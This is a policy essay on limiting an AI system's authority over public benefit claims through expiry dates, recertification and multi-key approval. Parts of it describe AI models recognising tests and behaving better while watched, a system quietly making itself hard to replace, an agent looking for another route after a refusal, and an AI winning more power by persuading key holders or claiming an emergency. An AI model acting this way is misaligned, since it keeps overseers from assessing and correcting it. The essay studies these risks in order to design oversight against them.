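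Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt make a much larger claim in *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025), which analyses about 60 years of state data. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that real output per person was about 27%, or $9,000, higher within ten years of a state adopting a sunset law. He adds that the effect is meaningfully smaller when they exclude poorly matched states, and that some groups of states show negative effects. It is hard to see how reviewing licensing boards could raise output that much. Many states adopted these laws within a few years of one another, when energy prices were swinging widely, and something other than the laws may explain much of the difference.

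Their distinction between two kinds of sunset is more useful to a drafter. An agency-based sunset sets an expiry date for a whole agency, while a rule-based sunset sets one for individual regulations. The gains from agency-based sunsets seem to come mostly in the first rounds of review, which remove the least useful agencies, and Quandt suggests that the survivors then learn how to pass a review. Only four states adopted rule-based sunsets, too few to show which kind works better, although Tennessee's estimated gain was about $3,000 per person. A grant to an AI system could use both, with one date for the whole grant and earlier dates for particular permissions, such as permission to ask for bank statements.

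Baugus and Bose published their study with the Mercatus Center, and Quandt works at the Cicero Institute. Both organisations, like Archbridge, generally favour free markets and lighter regulation, so evidence that sunset laws work supports their views. Still, Baugus and Bose reported Waller's result and the low termination rate, neither of which helps the case that sunset laws work.

### Winning agreement with an end date

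An expiry date may also affect whether people agree to a grant. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel studied 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007–2009 and found that 13% of those with sunset provisions became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones. But temporary bills may differ from permanent ones in other ways that help them pass.

Underhill and Ayres tested whether adding a sunset clause changes support for a law. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read a proposed health law with a liberal, neutral or conservative slant. Some versions had no expiry date, some expired after five years unless Congress renewed them, and some expired after five years unless the health department certified that the law had worked. Neither kind of sunset clause raised support overall. Both raised support for conservative laws, because liberals became more willing to accept them, but conservatives did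 not become more willing to accept liberal laws.

The participants were an online sample, not legislators, and the study was too small to give firm results for liberals and conservatives separately. It also measured only initial support, not whether temporary laws end. Still, it suggests a risk that sceptics will accept a wider grant to an AI because it is temporary, and then find that the principal renews it every time.

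### Drafting the clause

The most obvious choice is how long the term should be. El Salvador once had a law on oil duties that needed renewal every 60 days, while American states usually give their agencies terms of four to twelve years.

A drafter also has to decide whether the authority expires automatically or only comes up for review. In Texas's 2024–25 cycle, nine of the 12 bodies under review were not subject to abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025). A review without an expiry date can still produce useful changes, but the delegate keeps its authority unless someone acts to remove it. The same is true if the authority renews automatically whenever the delegate meets a target. For example, a clause that renewed the benefits grant whenever the error rate fell below 2% would have rewarded the system for letting difficult claims lapse.

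Reviewers should not depend on the delegate for their jobs. States mostly use auditors, legislative staff or special committees. Reviewers also need to check what the delegate tells them. Texas agencies report whether they have made the recommended changes. *The Implementation of Sunset Advisory Commission Management Actions* (Texas State Auditor's Office, 2024) describes auditors checking a selection of the changes reported as complete.

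Short extensions are useful when a review runs late, but they can become a way to avoid the decision. In late 2005, Congress extended expiring parts of the Patriot Act, a US counterterrorism law, by three months, and it renewed most of them in March 2006.

Finally, the clause must cover unfinished work. The US Bankruptcy Act of 1800 was due to expire after about five years, but it allowed bankruptcy cases already under way to continue to completion. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Sunset Act* generally gives an abolished agency a year to conclude its business. Both rules protect people halfway through a process. But they also create a loophole for a fast AI system, because if it may finish whatever it has started, it could open every claim in the queue on its last day.

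For the benefits agency, these clauses could follow the five already in the mandate:

6. This authority ends twelve months after it begins unless the head of the agency renews it in writing, for at most twelve months at a time.
7. She may renew it only after examiners who are independent of the vendor and of the system's managers have published a review. They must decide afresh a random sample of claims from the whole term.
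8. If the review is late, she may extend the authority once, by at most 60 days. During the extension, the system may decide only half as many claims a week as before.
9. When the authority ends, the system stops work on all claims. Its completed decisions stand, subject to appeal. Examiners take over the other claims, and no deadline runs against a claimant until an examiner has the file.

Engineers would also have to set the system's access credentials to expire on the same date.

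### Why twelve months

The agency went from 250 examiners to 50 in three years. If they left at a steady rate, the agency would have had about 183 after one year and 117 after two. The table shows how many of the 10,000 weekly claims each examiner would have to decide if the grant lapsed at different points. The normal load is 40 claims a week.

| Time since the grant began | Examiners left | Weekly claims per examiner after a lapse |
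|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 233 | 43 |
| 1 year | 183 | 55 |
| 2 years | 117 | 85 |
| 3 years | 50 | 200 |

With a three-year term, the first renewal decision would come when the agency could no longer manage without the system. If the grant lapsed after one year, the agency would face overtime and some delay, but it could cope.

A three-month term would make a lapse easier still, but the reviewers would know much less. Few people the system had wrongly refused would have finished an appeal, and the agency would not have seen a full year of seasonal changes in claims. If the examiners re-decide 1,600 claims each time, each review would also take 40 weeks of an examiner's time, so four a year would occupy more than three examiners full-time.

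Short terms also discourage investment. Underhill and Ayres cite expiring tax credits for renewable energy, which may deter the long-term investment they are meant to encourage. *Lasting Legislation* also lists disrupted planning among the harms of temporary laws. Suppose the vendor must spend 1.2 million to adapt its system to the agency's rules. To be sure of recovering that within one term, it would have to charge about 33,000 a month over three years, 100,000 over one year, or 400,000 over three months. It might instead spend less on the adaptation, most likely by neglecting rare and difficult claims, where improvements take longest to recover their cost.

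The agency can reduce this problem by paying for the adaptation itself, so that the vendor doesn't have to recover the cost from a contract that may end. It could also set different terms for different powers. The power to sort files could last three years, because mistakes are easy to correct, and the longer term would help the vendor plan ahead. The power to refuse claims would still expire after one year.

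### Planning around the date, and renewing by habit

A delegate that knows when its authority ends can prepare for that date. If Quandt is right, state agencies learned to do this within a few rounds of review. A vendor could tune the benefits system shortly before the examiners drew their sample, and a sufficiently capable system might take more care as the review approached. Sampling claims from the whole term makes it harder to influence the review this way. Examiners and claimants also need to prepare for the expiry date, so keeping it secret would not be a good alternative.

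Checking a sample of an AI system's decisions does not stop the system from making itself harder to replace. Over a year, it might reorganise the claim files in a way that suits it but that examiners find hard to follow. It could do this without intending to secure its own renewal, and the change might well speed up its work. The sampled decisions could all be correct even as it became steadily harder to let the system's authority expire.

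Dependence is the more serious problem. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return at expiry, not on the temporary policy itself. If the benefits agency's grant expires, the workload in the table returns, so by the third year its head will probably renew the grant even if the review is damning. Principals do sometimes let important authority lapse. Section 702, an American surveillance law, lapsed in 2026, and Congress let its 1994 ban on certain assault weapons expire after ten years. But no one had dismissed staff who would be needed again once the weapons ban ended.

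Annual expiry does not prevent this by itself. Three one-year grants can leave the agency with the same 50 examiners as a single three-year grant. They give the head of the agency two earlier chances to refuse renewal, at 55 and 85 claims per examiner, but she may not realise that these are her last good chances. The clause could require each review to publish the number of claims per examiner alongside the error rate. It could also set a ceiling of, say, 60 claims per examiner, and allow renewal above it only if she hires enough examiners to bring the number back down.

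## Recertifying an automated system

The annual review shows the head of the benefits agency how well the system decided last year's claims. If the vendor installs a new model the day after she renews the grant, she has authorised a model her examiners never assessed. Recertification addresses this by requiring a system to pass a technical assessment again to stay in use. A date, a change to the system or an incident can trigger the new assessment, and existing regimes differ in which triggers they use.

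### How long approvals last

Under the EU AI Act, certificates for some high-risk systems expire. A notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products) issues the certificate when a system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and at most four years for AI used for listed sensitive purposes. The provider can extend it by passing a reassessment. If the notified body finds before the certificate expires that the system no longer complies, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline.

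Many high-risk systems will never hold such a certificate. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight listed areas of sensitive use. One of the seven includes decisions about public benefits, so in the EU the agency's system would have no certificate to expire. The provider would still have to repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this as a new purpose or a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture.

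In 2026 the European Union postponed the requirements themselves. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

US federal agencies have been moving away from reauthorizing information systems on fixed dates. Before an agency runs a system, an official must sign an authorization to operate, which accepts the security risks. The authorization doesn't cover accuracy, so an authorized system could still wrongly refuse claimants. Authorizations traditionally last three years. *Ongoing Authorization*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, argues that a check every three years leaves dangerous blind spots, and it describes a move to decisions based on continuous monitoring.

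Agencies disagree about whether authorizations should also expire on a fixed date. The General Services Administration's (GSA) *Ongoing Authorization (OA) Program* drops the three-year renewal for systems that qualify and requires a new authorization only after a significant change or a breach that weakens the system's security. According to FAA (2020), even an ongoing authorization at the Federal Aviation Administration expires unless an official signs it at least every three years. If nobody acts, authority continues under the GSA's version but ends under the FAA's, which therefore keeps the advantage of a sunset clause.

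The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves medical devices without an expiry date and mainly reviews them again when they change. Software that learns from new data would need many such reviews. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can therefore ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the device. The plan describes each change, the method for developing and testing it, and its benefits and risks.

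The manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change outside the plan usually needs a new submission, and that departing from the plan can put the manufacturer in breach of the law. In one of the FDA's examples, a company may retrain patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms but may not add a new kind of prediction. In another, a company may extend a tool for examining skin lesions to more smartphone models but may not start offering it directly to patients.

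### Cruise and the missing footage

California requires permits for driverless cars, and its Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (Silicon Republic, *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks*, 2023).

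The DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed this second movement or shown the department footage of it. The department said it had learned of the movement from another government agency, according to its statement in PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM “Misrepresented” The Autonomous Cars’ Safety*. Cruise disputed this account. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor internet connection but had not told them about the dragging.

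The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two kinds of reason: the cars were unsafe, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no set length, and Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could resume driverless operations. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

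Misrepresentation is a useful ground for suspension when the delegate knows more than its overseer. The DMV didn't need to understand Cruise's software to see that a video had left something out, but it did need another source. A regulator that relies on the company for all its information may never discover such an omission. The DMV could also act quickly because San Francisco didn't depend on Cruise. Its riders could take a bus or an ordinary taxi.

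### The date, the change and the incident

| Regime | Length of approval | Earlier trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU certificate | At most 4 or 5 years | Substantial modification, or a finding that the system no longer complies | New assessment; suspension, restriction or withdrawal |
| US federal authorization to operate | Traditionally 3 years; no fixed term in some ongoing programmes | Significant change or security breach | New authorization |
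| FDA clearance with a change plan | No expiry date | Change outside the plan | Usually a new submission |
| California driverless permit | Open to suspension at any time | Unsafe performance or misrepresented safety information | Immediate suspension or revocation |

A scheduled assessment takes place even when nobody has noticed a problem, but it may come long after the problem begins. If a system gets worse at a random point in a four-year term, the next assessment is two years away on average. In that time, the benefits system would decide about 832,000 claims.

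A change trigger can prevent harm because the assessment comes before the new version goes into use. But the provider is usually the first to decide whether a change is big enough to count, and it can make a large change in many small steps. The FDA's guidance addresses this by asking manufacturers to assess planned changes in combination as well as one by one. The guidance also limits drift between products. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older one. Brown and Szewczyk note that if the older device has changed under a plan, the new device is compared with the version before those changes, until the FDA separately clears a later version.

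An incident is the best evidence that something has gone wrong, but it comes after the harm, and someone has to report it. When the benefits system began asking for bank statements, 300 claims a week lapsed. Because no claimant received a refusal to complain about, an incident trigger would probably have missed the problem. Recertification triggered by the change itself would have caught it if the assessors had looked beyond the error rate, which fell. The FDA asks manufacturers to check that a change has not worsened anything it was not meant to affect, and a similar check would have revealed the rise in lapsed claims.

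Under every regime in the table, a change trigger is unreliable when the system stays the same but the world around it changes. A model that handled last year's claims well may do badly after a recession or a new housing law.

### Certificates that outlast models

AI developers replace their models much more often than regulators renew certificates. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all appeared in 2026. If the agency's vendor changed models every six months, it would do so seven times before a four-year certificate expired. A strict change trigger would require an assessment each time. If each assessment took four months, each model would be in use for only two months before its successor arrived.

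Change plans solve this problem only for changes that a vendor can describe in advance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a more radical solution, in which an agent's authority shrinks and recovers as the evidence supporting it changes. The principal sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. Below that ceiling, the agent's authority depends on evidence that is both valid and applicable. A test result can remain a valid record of what the test found but stop being applicable because conditions no longer match those of the test.

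In Shajari's main example, evaluators have tested a trading agent in calm markets. When prices become volatile, the tests no longer support letting the agent trade alone, even though the agent has not changed. The software might then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval, or restrict the agent to making recommendations.

Orders the agent has already queued need separate treatment. The agent's authority gets a new version number each time it changes. If the software approved an order under version 41 and the current version is 42, a checkpoint rejects the order before it takes effect, and the agent has to request approval again. This would also help with the benefits system, which might have thousands of approved refusal letters waiting to go out when the agency cuts back the system's powers.

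Shajari, an independent researcher, tested a prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected outdated orders. He claims only that it worked in this setting, and it can respond only to changes that its monitoring detects.

Such a scheme would be hard to maintain once the agency depended on the automated system. Suppose examiners tested the benefits system when one claimant in ten was self-employed, and a recession then raised the share to three in ten. The software might withdraw the system's power to decide self-employed people's claims until examiners had retested it. The 50 remaining examiners would then receive 2,400 of these claims a week, or 48 each on top of their usual 40. The head of the agency would probably override the rule, or write a looser one to begin with.

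Restoring authority automatically is also riskier than reducing it automatically. A vendor that wants its system's powers back has to produce good test results, so the scheme is only as reliable as the tests.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the vendor offers a new model. Examiners decide 3,000 claims themselves, compare their decisions with the model's, and find no errors. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. At 8,000 claims a week, an error rate of 0.1% would still mean 8 wrong decisions a week.

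The test takes 75 weeks of an examiner's time. To lower the bound to one wrong decision a week, examiners would need 24,000 clean cases, which would take all 50 of them 12 weeks.

The calculation treats the cases as independent and typical of the claims the model will decide. If the 3,000 claims came from people at only 100 employers, and the model read all of an employer's payslips the same way, the agency might have learned little more than it would from 100 cases. The bound would then be about 3%, or 240 wrong decisions a week.

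It also assumes that the examiners are right. If they make mistakes in 1% of cases, even a perfect model will seem to have made about 30 errors in 3,000 cases. As the model becomes more capable, a larger share of its apparent errors will be the examiners' mistakes, and the examiners will find it harder to tell which ones are.

### When the system recognises the test

Adding more test cases doesn't make recertification reliable if the system behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests because their software recognised the test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while the cars were being driven. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone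 intending it.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

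Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that Apollo did not formally assess the model. In preliminary tests, the model often remarked that it was being evaluated, and Apollo therefore thought it would learn little without substantial further experiments. A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is, as may have happened in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

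These were general-purpose models in artificial scenarios. A system given only a claim file may be unable to distinguish a test claim from a real one, especially if examiners use real files. But if it detects the test batch and processes it more carefully, it could get all 3,000 test claims right and still get 160 of the next week's 8,000 wrong.

The annual review largely avoids this problem for the existing system, because it samples decisions the system has already made. A new model has no past decisions to sample. The agency could have it decide live claims alongside the old system without acting on the results, but a model that writes to claimants and never gets an answer may detect that its decisions don't count. A better test would be to give it real authority over 400 claims a week, with an examiner checking every refusal before it goes out. It would take seven and a half weeks to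 reach 3,000 claims.

### When recertification protects the incumbent

A replacement has to pass the same assessment, so a slow assessment can make it harder to remove a bad system. Suppose assessing a replacement for the benefits system would take nine months. Keeping the old system until then, with its 2% error rate, would mean about 6,200 more wrong decisions, but switching it off would leave about 312,000 claims undecided. Delays in recertification also complicated the Pentagon's move away from Claude.

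The EU's transitional rules give existing systems a further advantage. A high-risk system already in use when the requirements begin to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that installed a system in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years without meeting the requirements, if it made no significant design changes. A replacement bought in 2028 would have to meet them from the start. The rule spares agencies sudden disruption but discourages them from switching to a better system or improving the one they have.

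Lowering the standard for replacements would remove the delay but let in worse systems. The agency could instead assess a second system before it needs one, and approve it first for work that is easy to correct, such as sorting files. It could also retest the existing system whenever the tests become stricter, so that only the better system benefits from the process.

The mandate could add three clauses:

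10. The vendor may not change the model, its instructions or its tools until examiners have assessed the change. The agency may approve a planned change in advance if the plan specifies the tests, including tests of things the change is not meant to affect.
11. If an error harms more than 100 claimants, or the vendor withholds or misstates information about any serious error, the system loses the power to refuse claims until examiners have reassessed it.
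12. Any replacement must pass the same tests as the existing system, and the existing system must pass any new test that the agency sets for a replacement.

Clause 11 removes one power rather than all of them, much as the DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver. If the system refuses one claim in ten, the clause would send 800 claims a week to the 50 examiners, raising each examiner's load from 40 claims to 56. They could cope with that for a few weeks, so the vendor has reason to believe that the agency would enforce the clause.

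## Requiring several parties to agree before authority grows

The head of the benefits agency can rewrite any of the twelve clauses now in its mandate on her own, so the vendor would have to persuade only her to let the system decide 10,000 claims a week or reopen old ones. Under multi-key approval, a set number of separate people or bodies must consent to an action, so anyone who wants more authority for the system has to convince several of them.

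### The second person

The best-known rule of this kind protects American nuclear weapons. U.S. Air Force rules generally require at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, and both must be able to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that in missile silos the equipment also enforces the rule, because a launch takes two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn.

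The second person checks the procedure, not the decision behind it. Launch officers can tell whether an order is authentic, but the president alone decides whether to give it. People can do this kind of checking even when the delegate is much more capable than they are. It helps less when someone proposes to give an AI system more power, because no checklist can settle whether that is wise.

The 2013 version of the two-person rule, since replaced, let crews break it when an emergency threatened people's safety or the weapon's security (The President and the Bomb, *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*). A similar exception in a grant to an AI would be a weak point, because the AI could gain power by convincing one person that there was an emergency. An emergency exception should therefore allow people only to reduce the AI's authority.

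### Splitting a key

Software needs another way to make several people necessary. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir found one that relies on school geometry. Suppose the secret is 7. Draw a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step. Give one holder its height after one step (10), another its height after two (13), and another its height after three (16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. A single holder can draw a line through her point from any starting height, so she cannot work out the secret. To require three holders, Shamir's method replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to pin down. (Real schemes use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one share doesn't reveal even the secret's rough size.)

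To use the secret, the holders still have to reassemble it on one machine, which could keep a copy. With threshold signatures, each holder instead uses her share to produce part of a digital signature, and enough parts combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the key. The agency could set its access system to reject any increase in the AI's permissions that lacks such a signature. The rule would then bind the engineers too, as long as none of them could reconfigure the access system alone.

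Several people share control of the master key for the internet's root zone, the top-level directory that computers use to find domains such as .com, and the key is used in public ceremonies. IANA, the organisation that manages the directory, usually holds four ceremonies a year, according to its *Key Signing Ceremonies*. At each one, the master key signs the working keys for the next three months. A presentation by Ondřej Filip describes two sites, one in Virginia and one in California, each with seven volunteers from the technical community who serve as "crypto officers". At least three attend each ceremony, and cameras record all of it.

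Each officer has a key to a deposit box that opens only with a second key, held by the ceremony's administrator, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024). The boxes hold smart cards, and activating the hardware that stores the master key takes three of the seven cards (Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*). Verisign, which maintains the zone, prepares the signing request a month or two ahead, and outside auditors watch the ceremony (CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023)).

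The agency could copy the shared custody, fixed dates and witnesses, but the officers mainly confirm that everyone followed the script. People deciding whether to give an AI more authority can follow a script perfectly and still be persuaded to make the wrong decision.

### How many keys, and who holds them

Suppose the agency has five key holders, and each independently has a 20% chance of signing a request they should refuse. Exactly three sign 5.12% of the time, exactly four 0.64%, and all five 0.03%. A three-of-five rule therefore fails about 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for one official acting alone.

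That is the chance for a single request. If the delegate can ask 20 times and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one request succeeds is 1 − 0.942^20, or about 70%. The last column of the table shows how often a sound request passes if each holder approves it with 90% probability.

| Signatures needed | One bad request passes | At least one of 20 bad requests passes | A sound request passes |
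|---|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 20% | 99% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 70% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 13% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 59% |

A higher threshold blocks more bad requests but also more good ones. Limiting the number of requests does not block sound requests that are worth waiting for. If the agency may ask only twice a year, the three-of-five rule has about an 11% chance of failing during the year. The limit also has to cover reworded requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that AI agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. In practice, repeated attempts are not fully independent, since holders who have refused once may become warier or get tired of refusing.

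All these figures depend on the 20% rate, and a delegate more capable than the holders may persuade them much more often. If it persuades each of them 60% of the time, three-of-five approval fails 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single official. A majority rule makes a mistake more likely whenever each holder is more likely than not to be fooled. Requiring all five to approve would lower the failure rate to 8%, but it would also block many sound requests.

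Who appoints the holders matters as much as how many there are. If the head of the agency appoints all five, she can replace anyone reluctant to sign, and their five signatures may be no more of a check than hers alone. Instead, the national auditor, the legislature, the examiners' union, a claimants' organisation and the agency head could each choose one. The vendor should not hold a key. Holders also need to understand what they are signing, as the Air Force requires of its second person.

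### What the holders see

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) notes that the exchange's wallet accepted transactions with three of six signatures, and that the transaction used in the theft had three valid ones. The signers thought they were approving a routine internal transfer.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) traces how this happened. The attackers, a group linked to North Korea, compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the service whose web page Bybit used to approve transactions. They added code to the page that acted only when one of Bybit's signers was using it. When a signer approved a transfer, the code sent a different transaction to be signed, then restored the original details for the next signer to see. The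 transaction that Bybit's signers actually signed replaced the program controlling the wallet with one that the thieves controlled.

The signers' own devices probably showed signs of the switch, but mostly as unreadable strings of characters. The most important difference was a 1 instead of a 0 in one field, and Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with a 1 there in January.

Bybit's three signers all relied on the same web page, so altering that page was enough to deceive them all. The same thing can happen without hacking. If all five of the agency's holders rely on one briefing, and the briefing is misleading 20% of the time, a bad request passes 20% of the time whether the rule requires three signatures or five.

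Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, built only for the transfers Bybit needed, could have shown signers readable messages, and that an internal service could have checked each transaction against fixed policies. The agency could similarly show its holders a short, standard list of the system's current and proposed permissions, on equipment that neither the vendor nor the system's managers control. The access system would then apply exactly the list they had signed.

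Even a readable list may not be enough, because judging an action may require information that the action itself does not contain, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Raising the weekly limit on document requests from 400 to 450 looks harmless unless the holder knows it is the fifth such increase this year.

### Approval fatigue

Software developers authorise AI systems' actions more often than anyone else today, and there is good evidence that many of them stop paying attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

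To test attention directly, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making the checker the default. The testers had less to lose than most users because they were not working on their own projects.

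If the agency's five holders approved bad requests as often as these testers did, a three-of-five rule would let 98% of those requests through. The holders would probably do better, because people appear to read larger and rarer proposals more carefully. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

Giving reviewers better information might also help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

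Human key holders could adopt two features of Anthropic's checker. First, it sees the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision (Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). The holders could similarly record a provisional vote before reading the vendor's case. Second, automatic checking stops and a person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The checker is not a substitute for the holders, though. An earlier version missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

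### When every holder asks the same model

Even if the agency forbids a common briefing, the holders could in effect get one by privately asking the same AI model whether to sign. Suppose the model is wrong about a bad request 20% of the time and those who consult it always follow its advice. If two of the five holders consult it, the three-of-five rule fails 10.4% of the time instead of 5.8%. If three do, the rule fails 20% of the time, because the model's advice then determines enough signatures to grant the request.

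Using different models helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The estimate comes from the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and five are equivalent to 1.95. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

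Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an even higher correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three models together count as about 1.2 independent opinions. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies, but they may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

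The evidence is less clear on how far people absorb these errors. Spiro tested whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT's launch, and found no significant influence once he accounted for forecasters and models both moving towards the truth. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and these forecasters were much more accurate than the models. Holders who know little about benefit systems may defer more.

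Too little disagreement among the agency's holders can be a sign of shared errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that independent advisers often disagree even when the majority is right. If each of the five holders independently approved sound requests 90% of the time, all five would approve 59% of them, and six unanimous approvals in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. Such a run might mean the requests were easy, but it would be worth asking the holders how they reached their decisions.

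The holders also need something to check the models against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that using different AI models to review computer code reduces shared errors but can't show whether the code does what its owner intended. The agency's holders could check against the published benefit rules and a few dozen original claim files, with each holder reading a different sample.

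### Many to expand, one to suspend

If the holders wrongly refuse to expand the system's authority, the agency carries on as before, but if they wrongly expand it, some of the harm may be permanent. That is a reason to require many consents for expansion and few for suspension. Suppose each of the five holders has a 40% chance of noticing a real danger. The chance that they suspend the system is then 92% if any one of them can do so, but only 32% if suspension takes three votes.

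But if any one key holder can suspend the system, she can use that power to extract concessions. From the mid-17th century, any member of the Polish parliament could end a session and void everything it had passed. Foreign powers could cheaply bribe a single member, and only one session passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III. A key holder could similarly threaten to stop benefit payments unless the agency gave her union or party what it wanted. Honest mistakes also add up across key holders, so if each one needlessly suspends the system in 2% of months, the agency can expect about one needless suspension a year.

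The threat grows stronger as the agency comes to depend on the system. By the third year, stopping the system completely for two weeks would leave 16,000 claims undecided. Stopping only its refusals, as clause 11 does, would give the examiners a workload they could handle for a few weeks. A lone holder should therefore be able to suspend only powers the agency can manage without, and only for a short time and with published reasons.

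Someone also has to decide what happens if the holders still disagree when that time runs out. If the suspension continues until a majority lifts it, one holder can stop the system indefinitely when the others deadlock. If it always lapses, the vendor only has to wait. A compromise is to let the suspension lapse unless a second holder, from a different appointing body, confirms it. The chance that at least two of the five notice the danger independently is 66%, and the first holder's published reasons should raise that chance.

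A deadlock over expansion is simpler, because the reversion point (what happens if no one decides) is that the system keeps the authority it already has. Absence can still block a change that everyone wants. The root zone's designers allowed for this by appointing seven officers at each site, although only three are needed. But when the pandemic stopped officers from travelling in 2020, some posted their keys to IANA's staff and watched the ceremony by video. This allowed signing to continue but left the staff holding more of the keys. The agency could instead require each appointing body to name a deputy in advance.

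### A ladder with a fixed top

In September 2026, FedScoop published *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, an opinion piece by Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI. It proposes a way for US agencies to increase an AI system's authority through three levels. An advisory system reads approved information and makes proposals for a person to act on. A bounded agent takes reversible actions in a restricted environment, with short-lived credentials. A consequential agent can alter important records, run code on live systems or make decisions with legal or financial effects, and should first pass an independent evaluation.

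Each system would also come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, its access to data and networks, and what it can do without human approval. The agency's key holders would need much the same list. Tsipursky wants officials to approve each increase in authority deliberately but does not specify how many of them must agree.

With a ladder, a principal may be tempted to keep promoting an agent that performs well. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) object to this if good performance can raise the final limit on the agent's authority, as well as its authority within that limit. A good record suggests that an agent is competent, but not that it can resist an attacker's instructions or that its next version deserves the same trust. The agent may also have produced much of the record itself.

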